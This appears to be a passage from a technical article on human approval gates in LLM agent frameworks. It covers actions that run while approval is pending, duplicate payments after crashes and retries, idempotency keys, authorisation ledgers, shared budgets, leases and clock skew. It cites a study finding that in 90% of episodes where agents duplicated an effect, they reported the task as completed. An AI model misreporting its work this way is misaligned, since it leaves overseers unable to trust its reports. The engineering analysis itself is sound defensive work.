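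Strands Agents, which was not among Khan's six, avoids the misunderstanding by stating in its rules for interrupts that "All tools running concurrently will execute". A developer who reads that knows not to run a dependent action alongside the one awaiting approval.

Most of the problem is therefore a mismatch of expectations, which clearer documentation would reduce. The frameworks' designers also bear some responsibility, because LangGraph's rule is one that hardly anyone would choose. An operator might want a pause to stop one action or the whole run, but LangGraph's pause stops a parallel e-mail only if the e-mail falls in a later step.

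If a developer draws the graph, they can fix this by adding an edge from the approval to the e-mail node, so that the e-mail node runs only after the approval. If the parallel action is itself consequential, it can have its own approval, and the manager can answer both requests together.

### How often models request such actions

A model can choose several tool calls in one turn without anyone drawing an edge between them, so Khan measured how often models requested a consequential action in the same turn as a read. Khan wrote ten tasks, each offering one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and each model attempted every task 100 times. For a live test, Khan connected four models to LangGraph and used three tasks that tended to produce this combination.

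| Model | Ten tasks: requested together with a read | Live test: action ran during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (two versions) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, the action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 live runs, or 18%. With GPT-4o, the figure was 121 of 300 on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

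These rates are hard to generalize. GPT-4o combined the calls in 75 of 100 runs of a clean-up task and never in a transfer task, while Claude did so in 34 runs of the transfer task and never in the clean-up. Llama's rate was close to zero when Khan reached it through a routing service, and 8% through another provider. The models are also older. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested approvals with GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, but did not measure how often these models combine calls this way.

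A more serious problem is how Khan turned the models' calls into a graph. In the ten tasks, the consequential call is the one that a deployment would send for approval, and the calls beside it are lookups. If the shop attached the approval to its refund tool, the refund would wait while the lookups ran, which would do no harm. In the live test, however, Khan put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on the branch beside it. Whenever a model produced the combination, the action was therefore bound to run without waiting, and it did every time.

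The 215 runs measure how often four models requested a consequential action together with a lookup on tasks chosen for that purpose, not how often an approval attached to a refund tool would fail. Khan's results from the random workflows indicate that an action behind the approval would have waited. Khan notes that the 100% rate is roughly what the mechanism predicts and treats the models' requests as the uncertain part, but the paper doesn't discuss the changed position of the approval.

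The more relevant case is a turn with two consequential actions, only one of which needs approval, like the refund and the e-mail. Khan also tested five tasks that each combined two consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying people. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Khan chose these tasks because they contain two separate actions, so the result is weak evidence about everyday work.

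Khan ran a test on tasks written by others, using τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. Across 431 turns with tool calls, GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 turns that contained a consequential action combined it with a read. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 turns that contained one (about 17%), and Claude never did. Tasks that allow such combined requests may be fairly common, since the benchmark's reference solutions need at least two consequential actions in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks. But many of those actions may have to happen in order.

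When a model requests two consequential actions together and the first is waiting for approval, the second can run only if no approval rule covers it. According to OpenAI's *human in the loop*, the Agents SDK doesn't execute a call that needs approval, and at the end of the turn it pauses the run and returns all the pending approvals together. If the shop's rules covered both the refund and the e-mail, both would wait.

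Public bug reports also contain no confirmed case. Khan searched the issue trackers of all six frameworks and found thirteen direct reports of a failed approval, resumption or cancellation. Five concern parallel approvals, but they describe answers going to the wrong place or nodes running again, not an action that took effect while someone was deciding. Operators might not notice such an action, or might blame the tool for it, so the lack of reports doesn't show that it never happens. On current evidence, the failure is easy to reproduce and probably uncommon, and it depends heavily on which actions the shop has marked for approval.

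### Three ways to handle the neighbouring action

Khan argues that a designer has only three options, given two assumptions. The first is that branches of one step can run at the same time and produce effects independently. The second is that an approval suspends only its own branch and nobody can answer it until the step returns control to the application.

Under these assumptions, the e-mail node can reach its commit point before the manager has decided. Unless something delays it, the e-mail is sent during the pause. Either the step's own scheduler or a component outside the schedule can delay it. If the scheduler holds back every neighbouring effect until the decision, those effects no longer run in parallel with the approval. The remaining option is a separate check of the decision's current state, which every action must pass before it takes effect.

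Khan presents the argument only as a division into cases, but it helps rule out remedies that look promising. Saving checkpoints more reliably, for instance, changes nothing, because the step sends the e-mail regardless of what the runtime stores afterwards. The separate check also doesn't have to come from an outside product, since a framework's developers could build it into the framework.

Khan writes that none of the tested frameworks serialises effects in this way. That is true of LangGraph's basic `interrupt()`, but LangChain's batched review, which Xia and colleagues tested, comes close. It halts execution if a tool call needs review, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*. The review comes before any call from the turn runs, so the e-mail probably waits as well, even though LangChain's reference page says that automatically approved tools "execute immediately".

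If the manager takes four hours to decide, serialising makes every other action from that turn wait four hours too, including ones that have nothing to do with the refund. A designer can reduce this delay by holding back only actions that change something. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in agent software, describes a similar division for a different purpose. Many products start read-only calls before the model has finished its reply, while writes and anything that needs approval wait. With the same division during a pause, the agent could keep looking up orders while holding the e-mail, provided that somebody has classified each tool correctly.

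A separate check can be more selective, but someone still has to classify the actions. SoundGate, the check that Khan built, holds each action marked as needing approval until that action gets its own decision, and lets unmarked actions through immediately. It would therefore let the customer's e-mail go out during the pause unless the shop had marked it. In Khan's comparison, SoundGate stopped all the neighbouring actions because the test programs had submitted them as needing approval. An `interrupt()` in front of each action would have held them on LangGraph too.

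### Later releases

Khan got the same result in two adjacent LangGraph releases, the newer of which was 1.2.7. LangChain's documentation from late November 2026 covers features that need version 1.2.12 or later, but it contains no rule for holding back a neighbouring node that has no interrupt. It also still describes the runtime as executing all selected nodes in parallel. This suggests that the behaviour has not changed, although documentation can lag behind the code.

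Deng and colleagues tested newer releases and models in November 2026, but none of their tests placed an unreviewed action beside a pending approval. In 300 paired cases, no model carried out an action that the reviewer had denied. The models already had the reviewer's decision when they chose their calls, so this result doesn't show what a framework does while it waits. The researchers also ran saved requests through LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and both frameworks handled the approvals correctly in the valid runs.

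The researchers found that approved actions can fail to run when approvals are handled in parallel. In Google's Agent Development Kit 2.14.0, they requested two order cancellations at once and approved both in a combined reply. Only one cancellation went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. Both went through when the approvals arrived as separate replies. CrewAI 1.15.37, which by then could hold a step for approval, withheld all 672 rejected actions but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones. This happened because it did not reschedule the approved step after a pause in a parallel section.

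A team can test its LangGraph release with a graph of two parallel nodes, one that calls `interrupt()` and one that writes to a log. If a log entry appears before anyone responds to the interrupt, that release still runs parallel actions while an approval is pending. The test is worth repeating with the team's usual approval method, since middleware that reviews calls before any tool starts may give a different result from an interrupt inside a node.

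## Retries, resumed sessions and using an approval once

A manager who approves one refund expects one payment, but two common problems can cause a second and leave the customer with $1,000. A resumed run may repeat code that ran before the pause, or a session that gets no reply from the payment service may send its request again. Better record-keeping in the agent's own software prevents most repeated code. When a reply is missing, the shop usually needs the payment service's help to find out whether the refund was paid.

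### Restarting a step or replaying a journal

LangGraph restarts an interrupted node from its first line. If a node issues a $50 apology voucher and then asks the manager about the refund, it issues a second voucher when she answers.

Workflow engines such as Temporal avoid this with a journal, a durable log of each completed operation and its result. A restarted workflow runs its code from the beginning, but when it reaches an operation that is already in the journal, the engine returns the recorded result instead of performing the operation again. The customer therefore gets only one voucher, even though the voucher code runs twice. This works only if the second run reaches the same operations in the same order, so anything unpredictable, including each call to the language model, has to go in the journal too.

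For *Stop Means Stop*, Khan let a Temporal workflow perform an effect, shut down the process running it while it waited for approval, and delivered the decision to a fresh process with nothing cached. The fresh process replayed the whole history, and the effect still happened only once. Khan also tested the agent frameworks, using a step that performs an effect before the approval:

| Framework | Effect after approval and resumption | What the framework keeps across the pause |
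|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Happened twice | Checkpoint; the node starts again |
| LangGraph.js | Happened twice | Checkpoint; the node starts again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Happened once | Progress through the steps |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Happened once | Results of completed work |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Happened once | Results of completed work |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Not applicable |

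LangGraph can behave like a journal if developers wrap side effects in tasks, as LangChain advises. When the workflow resumes, the runtime retrieves the results of those tasks from storage.

The LlamaIndex result applies to steps that had finished before the pause. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan quotes LlamaIndex's warning that a step that waits for a person restarts from the beginning when the answer arrives, so developers must make the earlier code in that step safe to repeat. A voucher sent earlier in the same step as the question could therefore go out twice in LlamaIndex too.

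When Khan abruptly killed LangGraph 1.2.9, it repeated work it had already stored as complete, but it did not do so after an ordinary interrupt. CrewAI 1.15.2 repeated completed methods after restoring a checkpoint, which contradicts its documentation.

Khan also reported a race in LangGraph that can make the outcome of a crash depend on the machine. According to LangChain, LangGraph's strictest durability setting, `sync`, saves changes before the next step starts. When a task finishes, LangGraph hands the writes for its results and a new checkpoint to a shared pool of threads without fixing their order. If the process dies while saving the checkpoint, the new session reuses the task's results if they reached storage. Otherwise, it runs the task again, including any payment the task makes.

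When the crash came at the same point, one machine repeated the effect and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate on different operating systems, and by July 2026 three patches had been proposed to make LangGraph save the results first. Until a team has such a fix, a crash test that produces one payment on a developer's laptop is weak evidence that the production server won't pay twice.

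Even a correctly ordered journal can return only the results recorded in it. If the payment goes through but the session crashes before recording it, the journal is the same as if the payment had never happened. Khan's Temporal test did not cover this case, because the effect had completed before the process stopped and Khan had limited each operation to one attempt.

### What the sender cannot find out

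The session could record the refund before or after paying it, but a crash between the two steps can cause an error in either order. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe this problem for an agent that creates pull requests (proposed code changes). If the agent records the action first and then crashes, a recovery that relies on the record skips an action that never happened. If the agent acts first and then crashes, the recovery repeats the action. Putting both steps in one transaction would solve the problem, but the outside service can't join a transaction in the caller's database.

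Khan's check, SoundGate, marks the refund as released before the session pays it, and rejects any repeat as a duplicate. If the session crashes after the refund is marked but before it is paid, SoundGate will reject the retry too, and the customer gets nothing until somebody notices.

Birrell and Nelson described the underlying uncertainty in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984), which presents a system for making calls to another machine work like local ones. A call that returns has run exactly once, but a call that fails may have run once or not at all, and the caller receives no indication of which.

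Before retrying, the session can ask the payment service for a list of recent refunds and resend the request only if this one is missing. However, Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no number of checks is enough if a request can be delayed for an unknown time.

The proof compares two worlds that begin with the same timeout at time t₀. In the "absent" world, the request never runs. In the "late" world, it is still in a queue and will run at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the time a new refund takes to appear in the list.

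1. In the absent world, the customer gets the money only if the session sends the request again. Suppose its policy always does so by t₀ + T.
2. If δ > T + λ, every look at the list up to that moment gives the same result in both worlds.
3. The policy depends only on what the session observes, so it sends the request again in the late world too.
4. In the late world, the original request then runs as well, and the customer receives $1,000.

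Waiting solves the problem if there is a guaranteed maximum delay Δ, because checking at t₀ + Δ + λ is then conclusive. Few services document such a limit.

The receiving service's help is also needed when the network is reliable. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that a network can discard duplicate copies of a message, but not a duplicate request that the application creates. The network handles the application's retry as a new message, so only the application at the other end can recognise that both messages are requests for the same refund.

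Li measured the problem in 25,930 episodes with nine recent models and six simulated services. When a write had succeeded and only the reply was missing, frontier models told to act exactly once made a duplicate in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. The same models made a duplicate in 56% of episodes when the request was still on its way, and in 74% when the network delivered the request twice. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. These results show that a more careful model is a poor remedy when a look-up can't reveal what happened. Li injected the faults deliberately, so the figures don't measure how often real services fail this way.

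Some actions are harmless to repeat. In Li's simulated billing service, for instance, refunding the same charge again changes nothing. But if a shop pays customers by ordinary transfer, repeating the transfer pays them again.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the payment service recognise a retry. The session attaches the same key to the refund request and to every retry. The service issues the refund only if it hasn't already stored the key, and otherwise returns the earlier outcome. Under Stripe's rules, which Li's billing service follows, reusing a key with different parameters produces an error.

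In the scenario from Li's proof where the original request arrives late, that request and the retry now carry the same key. The service makes the payment when the first of them arrives and returns the stored result for the other. The session can therefore keep retrying until it gets a reply. However, the service must store the key and make the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies arrive together, it may find no stored key for either and pay twice.

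When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had either sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on a retry. When software outside the model attached the keys, every required effect happened exactly once in 99% of episodes. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) also concludes from a pilot that identifiers supplied by the model don't reliably prevent duplicates, so the shop's own code should create and store the key.

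Some protocols leave keys optional. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol that requires a key in its ordinary web interface but not in its MCP version. An MCP client can therefore complete a purchase with a valid message that has no key. Repeating that message can repeat both the payment and the order.

Keys also expire. The commercial system that Pan and Hou describe returns a stored result for 24 hours by default. If a run crashes on Friday evening and resumes on Monday, it can retry with the correct key and still repeat the action.

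Khan lists three ways to create a key:

| Key | Example | When it changes by mistake | When it wrongly matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the business action | `refund:order-1187` | A developer uses different names for the same refund | The order needs another genuine refund |
| Hash of the arguments | Hash of order, amount and reason | The model words the reason differently on a retry | The customer is due two identical refunds |
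| Framework call identifier | `call-7f3` | The framework issues a new identifier when it repeats the step | Two calls share an identifier |

A business name stays the same after a crash or a change of wording, so Khan used this kind in every integration. But somebody must decide in advance which actions count as the same. If the shop refunds $50 for late delivery and later $50 for a missing part, and both refunds are named `refund:order-1187`, the system treats the second as a repeat of the first.

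Khan considers argument hashes stable because repeated code passes the same arguments. That is true when software replays a saved call, but a model that generates the call again may change "arrived broken" to "damaged in transit", which changes the hash. A hash that includes the time can also change between attempts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a hash of the agent's identifier, the action, its payload and a time bucket. If the buckets are an hour long and the software recomputes the hash for each attempt, a request at 13:59 and its retry at 14:01 get different hashes. Computing the hash once and saving it before the first attempt avoids this.

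Using a framework's call identifier takes the least work. A team can check whether it stays the same after a restart by crashing a test run, restarting it and comparing the identifiers.

Khan says that mistakes with keys fail safely, because an action is missed or refused rather than done twice. This is true when two genuine refunds share a key, at least in SoundGate, which visibly refuses the second one. A payment service that returns stored results is less helpful, because it reports success for a refund it never made. Khan's claim doesn't hold when every attempt gets a new key. SoundGate would then treat each attempt as a separate action, and Khan acknowledges that it would lose its protection against replays.

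### One decision and two tokens

Many systems turn an approval into a single-use token that a session must present before it can act. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a system can still pay twice. A user confirms a $500 transfer, and the issuer creates token z₁. The transfer succeeds, but the agent never receives the acknowledgement, so it asks for the transfer again. The issuer would refuse z₁ because it has already been used, but it has no record connecting z₁ to the user's decision. It therefore creates a new token, z₂, and the agent transfers another $500.

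Each token worked once, as designed. Xu and colleagues call the failure semantic replay: a system uses one authorisation more often than the person allowed, although it never reuses a token. Their remedy, CapLease, counts uses of the decision itself. It identifies an authorisation by

α = (σ, e_u, b)

where σ is the action, e_u is the person's confirmation and b is the number of times the action may happen. The action's identity is

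σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)

which combines the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. For the refund, b is 1, and e_u identifies the manager's answer to one particular request.

CapLease's ledger database allows only one record for each pair (σ, e_u). If the agent asks again after a lost reply, it gets the existing record. If the customer is later due another $500, the manager confirms again, and her new e_u creates a new record. The ledger can therefore distinguish two identical refunds if she approved both. Identifying refunds by a business name or an argument hash would not guarantee this. The pair does not include the executing session, so a new session gains no new authority.

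The scheme depends on each decision keeping the same e_u. If the approval page creates a new one each time the manager's browser resends her click, one decision can produce two records. The scheme also depends on recognising different descriptions of the same action. Xu and colleagues tested this with 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of equivalent pairs that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same in the test.

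### A crash at each state

Each permitted use is a slot in the ledger that moves through three states. **Issued** means the authorisation exists and no session has claimed it. **Prepared** means a session has claimed it and may have sent the request. **Committed** means the ledger holds a valid receipt from the payment service.

The move from Issued to Prepared is a compare-and-set, so only one session can make it. The ledger then creates the idempotency key

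k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

by hashing together the record's identifier ν, the slot number j and the name of the tool. These inputs don't change, so every later attempt uses the same key. Here is the $500 refund with a crash at each point:

| When the session or ledger process crashes | Stored state | What happens after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ledger stores the approval | No record | The agent asks again with the same confirmation, and the ledger creates the record |
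| Before a session claims the slot | Issued | A new session claims the slot and pays |
| After the claim, before the request leaves | Prepared | The new session sends the request with k, and the payment service pays |
| After the payment, before the ledger stores the receipt | Prepared | The new session sends the request with k, and the payment service returns the earlier receipt |
| After the ledger stores the receipt | Committed | The new session finds the refund complete and closes the ticket |

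In every row, the customer ends up with $500. A new session that finds "Prepared" can't tell whether the payment has happened, but the same request is correct in both cases.

The guarantee is a chain of limits:

effects ≤ admissions ≤ issued slots ≤ budget

The unique record and a slot counter keep the number of issued slots within the budget b. The compare-and-set admits at most one execution per slot. The payment service then uses k to ensure that all attempts for that slot produce at most one payment. If the service ignores k, the ledger still limits admissions, but one admission can cause two payments.

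A retry can also pay again if the key has expired, for example when a slot stays in "Prepared" for three days and the payment service deletes keys after one day. The shop should stop automatic retries before the key expires and have somebody check the payment.

LangGraph does not provide the exclusive claim by itself. In Khan's tests, several processes resumed the same paused approval at once, and in 36 of 40 configurations all of them carried out the approved action. Khan's fix makes each process first claim the approval in shared storage, so that one proceeds and the others stop before any node runs.

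### How CapLease performed

Xu and colleagues first measured how often agents ask for the same action again. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome, and ran each combination three times, for 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 trajectories (39.8%).

| Uncertain outcome | Agent proposed the action again |
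|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |

It is often reasonable for an agent to propose an action again, since the action may not have happened, but it is a mistake to grant new authority in response. A system that tracked only individual tokens issued a new token for each of 4,036 repeated proposals, while CapLease issued none and still allowed every legitimate first action.

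To test the effect of crashes, the researchers ran 12,000 schedules in which they killed and restarted processes at twelve points. No schedule revived a used authorisation, admitted too many executions or duplicated an effect, as long as the receiving service honoured the key. In a control test with a service that did not honour it, duplicates appeared when the effect happened before the ledger had its receipt. This agrees with Li's proof and means a shop can't get the whole guarantee just by improving its own software.

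CapLease gives the session a signed document that describes the authorisation. To test whether that document matters, Xu and colleagues built a Server Ledger that has the same records, states and keys but gives the session only a reference to the stored record. The Server Ledger prevented the same failures as CapLease in every test, which is unsurprising because both designs use the same mechanism for counting. An organisation that already stores decision records can therefore add the states and the key to its existing database without adopting a new kind of token.

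No ledger of this kind catches every error in recovery. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* points out that an agent that regenerates its plan after a failure may take a new and wrong action, which a search for repeats will miss. CapLease would block a refund to the wrong order because the manager confirmed different arguments, but only if refunds to that order also have to pass the gate.

### One approval shared by several agents

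An approval can cover a total rather than a single action. Suppose customers complain about a faulty batch of coffee machines, and the shop's manager approves up to $500 in compensation. A coordinating agent delegates the work to two other agents and gives each a limit of $300. Each pays out $280, which is within its own limit, but together they spend $560, more than the manager approved.

Idempotency keys don't prevent this, because the payments are different and rightly have different keys. A shared balance doesn't prevent it either if each agent reads the balance and then pays, because the same lost update can happen there as in the decision record. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that the final balance can look correct even when both agents have spent the last $100.

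An atomic counter solves the problem as long as both agents can reach it. If a network fault separates the agents, neither can tell whether the other has spent the last $100. Zhu and Wang prove that keeping the same money available to both therefore risks overspending.

Alternatively, the coordinator can divide the budget beforehand. It must deduct each agent's $250 share from its own balance, so that the shares add up to no more than $500. Each agent can then pay from its share without contacting anyone, and the total stays within the limit regardless of the order of events. CapLease does the same when an agent delegates, using up or reserving part of the parent's budget to create the child's authority.

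Dividing the money between the agents may leave neither with enough for a payment that their combined funds would cover. If one has $30 left and the other $40, neither can pay a customer who is due $60. They can pool what remains, but only while they can communicate.

Taking money back from an agent that isn't responding is riskier. In Zhu and Wang's example, a coordinator has permission to make two payments and assigns one to worker A and one to worker B.

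1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator hits its time limit, declares A dead and takes back A's permission.
4. B receives that permission and makes another payment.
5. A's original request finally completes, which makes three payments on an approval for two.

Every allocation added up correctly at the time. The mistake was to count a payment with an unknown outcome as a payment that had not happened. Zhu and Wang's rule accounts for every unit of the budget in one of six categories:

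available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while it moves between agents, and reserved once an agent sets it aside for a particular payment. It is quarantined when the payment request may have been sent but the result is unknown, and committed after a valid receipt. Quarantined money becomes available again only if the payment service certifies that it did not accept the request and will not accept it later. A timeout alone never releases it. If the coordinator cannot get this certification, it forfeits the money, and nobody may spend it under this approval.

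This bounds the total only if the agent also reserves the most that a payment could cost, including fees, and every payment goes through the controlled service. Zhu and Wang proved that the limit holds under those conditions and checked small cases with model-checking software and deliberate crashes. Their tests caught a faulty version that returned money after a timeout. They did not test live models or a production system, so we don't know how much money a real deployment would leave in quarantine. If the shop forfeits $250, it may have to ask the manager for another approval even though no customer received that money.

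## Time limits, clocks and fencing tokens

Without a time limit, a session could use a refund approval a year after the manager gave it, and a crashed session could keep its right to act and block the run permanently. Time limits prevent both problems, but they depend on clocks, and clocks on different machines show different times. A session can also freeze and resume only after its limit has passed.

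### Leases

A lease is a right that lapses at a stated time unless the holder renews it. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for workstations that keep local copies of files from a shared server. A workstation with a ten-second lease on a file can use its copy for that long without contacting the server. The server delays any change to the file until every leaseholder has agreed to it or the leases have run out. A crashed workstation can therefore delay a change by ten seconds at most.

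An approval pipeline can use leases to limit how long an approval lasts and to control which session may act for a run. With a 60-second lease on an approval, the manager's "yes" permits a $500 refund only within the next 60 seconds. (The deadline for answering the request is a separate limit, which a write to the decision record enforces.) A session might hold a 30-second lease on a run and renew it every ten seconds while it works. If the session crashes, another session can take over once the lease expires.

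A shorter lease reduces the wait after a crash but must be renewed more often. From a trace of one file server, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to 10% of its level without leases. Total traffic would be within 5% of its level with leases that never expire, so longer leases would reduce it only slightly more.

A lease on a run must also outlast short failures of the service that grants it. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service in which five machines elect one as master. Elections usually took a few seconds but sometimes took 30. If sessions held ten-second leases from such a service, a slow election would force healthy sessions to stop.

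### How long the holder can rely on a lease

The server starts counting when it grants the lease, but the holder can use the lease only after the message arrives. Gray and Cheriton give the holder's safe term as

t_c = max(0, t_s − (m_prop + 2·m_proc) − ε)

Here t_s is the term the server grants, m_prop is the message's time on the network, m_proc is the time each machine takes to process it, and ε is the allowance for clock uncertainty. Suppose a session gets a 30-second lease, the message takes 40 milliseconds on the network and 5 at each end, and the clocks may differ by 250 milliseconds:

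t_c = 30 − (0.04 + 0.01) − 0.25 = 29.7 seconds

If the delays exceed the lease term, the holder's usable time is zero. Such a lease is worse than none, because the server must still honor it even though the holder can't use it.

A session can rarely measure how long a particular message took, but it doesn't need to if it counts the lease time from when it sent its request. The server can't have granted the lease before then, so the lease can't end sooner than t_s after that. A slow reply leaves the session less time to use the lease but creates no danger.

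Clock errors are dangerous in only two cases. If the server's clock runs fast, the server may give the run to session B while session A is still within its term. If session A's clock runs slow, A may continue after its term has ended. A slow server clock or a fast session A clock only wastes time.

Gray and Cheriton assume that clocks agree to within ε, but they note that leases can also work if all clocks only run at nearly the same speed, because the server can then send a duration instead of a time of day. Suppose any clock may run up to 10% fast or slow. Then 30 seconds on the server's clock may last only 30 / 1.1 = 27.3 real seconds, during which a slow holder's clock advances by 0.9 × 27.3 = 24.5 seconds. The holder should therefore stop when its own clock has counted 24.5 seconds. Ordinary computer clocks are far more accurate than this, so the holder usually loses little time.

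### How late a time-limited approval can be used

When an approval passes between services, one machine writes the expiry time and another compares it with its own clock. Santos-Grueiro studied a design in which the approval service issues a single-use grant for one exact action, and the receiving service accepts the grant as it carries the action out. If the grant lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of a common time, a machine-checked proof shows that the receiving service can accept it at most τ + 2ε after issue. The bound follows in four steps:

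1. The approval service issues the grant at true time t₀. Its clock may be fast by ε, so the expiry it writes is at most t₀ + ε + τ.
2. The payment service accepts the grant only while its own clock shows a time no later than that expiry.
3. The payment service's clock may be slow by ε, so at true time t it shows at least t − ε.
4. Acceptance therefore requires t − ε ≤ t₀ + ε + τ, which means t − t₀ ≤ τ + 2ε.

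Suppose the grant lasts 60 seconds and each clock may be wrong by up to ε, here half a second. At 14:00:00 the approval service's clock is half a second fast, so it writes an expiry of 14:01:00.5. The payment service's clock is half a second slow and doesn't reach that time until 14:01:01. The refund can therefore go through 61 seconds after the approval service issued the grant. With the opposite errors, the payment service would start refusing the grant after 59 seconds. A grant that lasts less than 2ε may already have expired when it arrives.

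The extra time is tiny on well-maintained machines. Santos-Grueiro estimated that the clocks of two virtual machines in the same cloud zone differed by less than 0.85 milliseconds. But the bound holds only if the clock error stays within the assumed ε, and a payment service whose clock is an hour slow can accept a grant an hour late. The bound also applies only to when the service checks the grant, so the write that follows may finish slightly after the expiry.

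The same experiments show roughly how short a limit can be. When sixteen workers shared one client process, the median delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost every 100-millisecond grant expired unused. With a separate process for each worker, the median fell to about 21 milliseconds, and at least 95% of grants for separate targets succeeded within the same limit. No language model ran between issue and use in these tests. An agent that has to call a model after the grant is issued would need a much longer limit, so it's better to issue the grant as the last step before the action.

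### Why a withdrawn approval can still work

Suppose the manager withdraws her approval ten seconds after the approval service issues the 60-second grant. The approval service updates its record, but the payment service checks only the grant, which is genuine, unexpired and unused. The payment service can accept the refund for another 50 seconds, or 51 with the clock errors above. Santos-Grueiro includes a machine-checked example of this sequence.

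Every component works as designed. The grant lets the payment service make payments without contacting the approval service each time, so the payment service receives no notice of the withdrawal. To revoke a grant immediately, the two services must coordinate in some way. A shorter grant only reduces how long payments can continue after the withdrawal.

The approval page can at least show the manager that a withdrawal may not have taken effect yet. Gray and Cheriton's file server does not report a change as complete while a client may still hold a conflicting lease. Similarly, the page could show "withdrawal pending" until the payment service confirms that it will refuse the grant, or until τ + 2ε has passed since the grant was issued. It can then report whether the refund went through or the withdrawal succeeded.

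If the approval service loses its list of outstanding grants in a crash, it can't treat them as cancelled, because the payment service will still accept them. Gray and Cheriton recommend that a file server store the longest term it has granted and, after a crash, wait that long before it allows changes. An approval service can do the same before it confirms that any grant has been withdrawn.

### Limits on the number of actions

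A fast agent can do far more than a person within a 60-second limit. If the shop gives an agent standing permission to edit customer records and then withdraws it, an agent that makes v edits per second can make up to v × T more during a time limit of T seconds. With a 60-second limit, that is 60 edits at one per second and 6,000 at 100 per second.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes permissions that last for n actions instead of a fixed time. After n actions the agent must ask for a new permission, and the authority refuses if it has revoked the old one. The agent can therefore take at most n actions after the revocation, however fast it is.

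Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation. In the main test, an agent took 100 actions per time step and the authority revoked its permission at the start:

| Method | Setting | Actions after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 60 steps | 6,000 |
| Regular check with the authority | Every 23 steps | 2,400 |
| Revocation message to the agent | 5 steps to arrive | 500 |
| Action limit | 50 actions | 50 |

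For each method, all ten runs gave the same number, because the simulated agent worked at a constant speed and the results follow from multiplication. The 120-fold difference between the time limit and the action limit reflects the chosen settings, because a time limit of half a step would also have allowed 50 actions. The advantage of the action limit is that it would still allow only 50 actions if the agent became ten times faster.

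The action limit's advantage disappeared when agents were slower. In a simulated bank with ten slower agents, the time limit allowed 29.9 unauthorised actions on average and the action limit allowed 32.3. In a third test the action limit did 184 times better, but the time limit was 3,000 steps in a 300-step simulation, so it never expired. Parakhin recommends against giving time-limited permissions to agents that take more than about ten actions per second, but none of the simulations tests that threshold.

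An action limit requires one renewal for every n actions, so renewals equal 2% of actions when n is 50 and 10% when n is 10. The limit has no end date, so an agent that uses 10 of its 50 actions can use the other 40 next month. A large refund and a corrected address each count as one action. The limit also applies to each permission separately, so ten agents with 50 actions each can take 500 in total.

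Using both limits covers some of these gaps. The agent must then renew its permission after n actions or T seconds, whichever comes first, so it can take at most the smaller of n and v × T actions after a revocation. The authority or the receiving service should keep the count, because a session that stores it in a checkpoint may restore an old value after a crash. An action limit doesn't help when a manager withdraws approval for a single refund, because the limit is already one and that payment is the one the manager wanted to stop.

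### Two live sessions for one run

Leases on runs have a weakness that better clocks can't remove. Suppose the shop has another agent, which sets prices that the manager has approved. Because of the faulty batch, she approves cutting the price of the coffee machine from $500 to $400, and later corrects it to $450. Setting a price is idempotent, so the shop has not given these requests idempotency keys.

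| Time | Session A | Session B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Gets a 30-second lease | | $500 |
| 14:00:20 | Finds 10 seconds left on its lease, then freezes | | $500 |
| 14:00:30 | Lease expires | | $500 |
| 14:00:35 | | Gets a lease, loads the checkpoint and sets $400 | $400 |
| 14:10:00 | | Sets the corrected price | $450 |
| 14:12:00 | Starts running again and sets $400 | | $400 |

The manager approved both prices, and session A checked its lease before acting. The shop still sells the machine for $50 less than the latest price she approved. Idempotency doesn't help, because repeating an old write after a newer one undoes the newer one.

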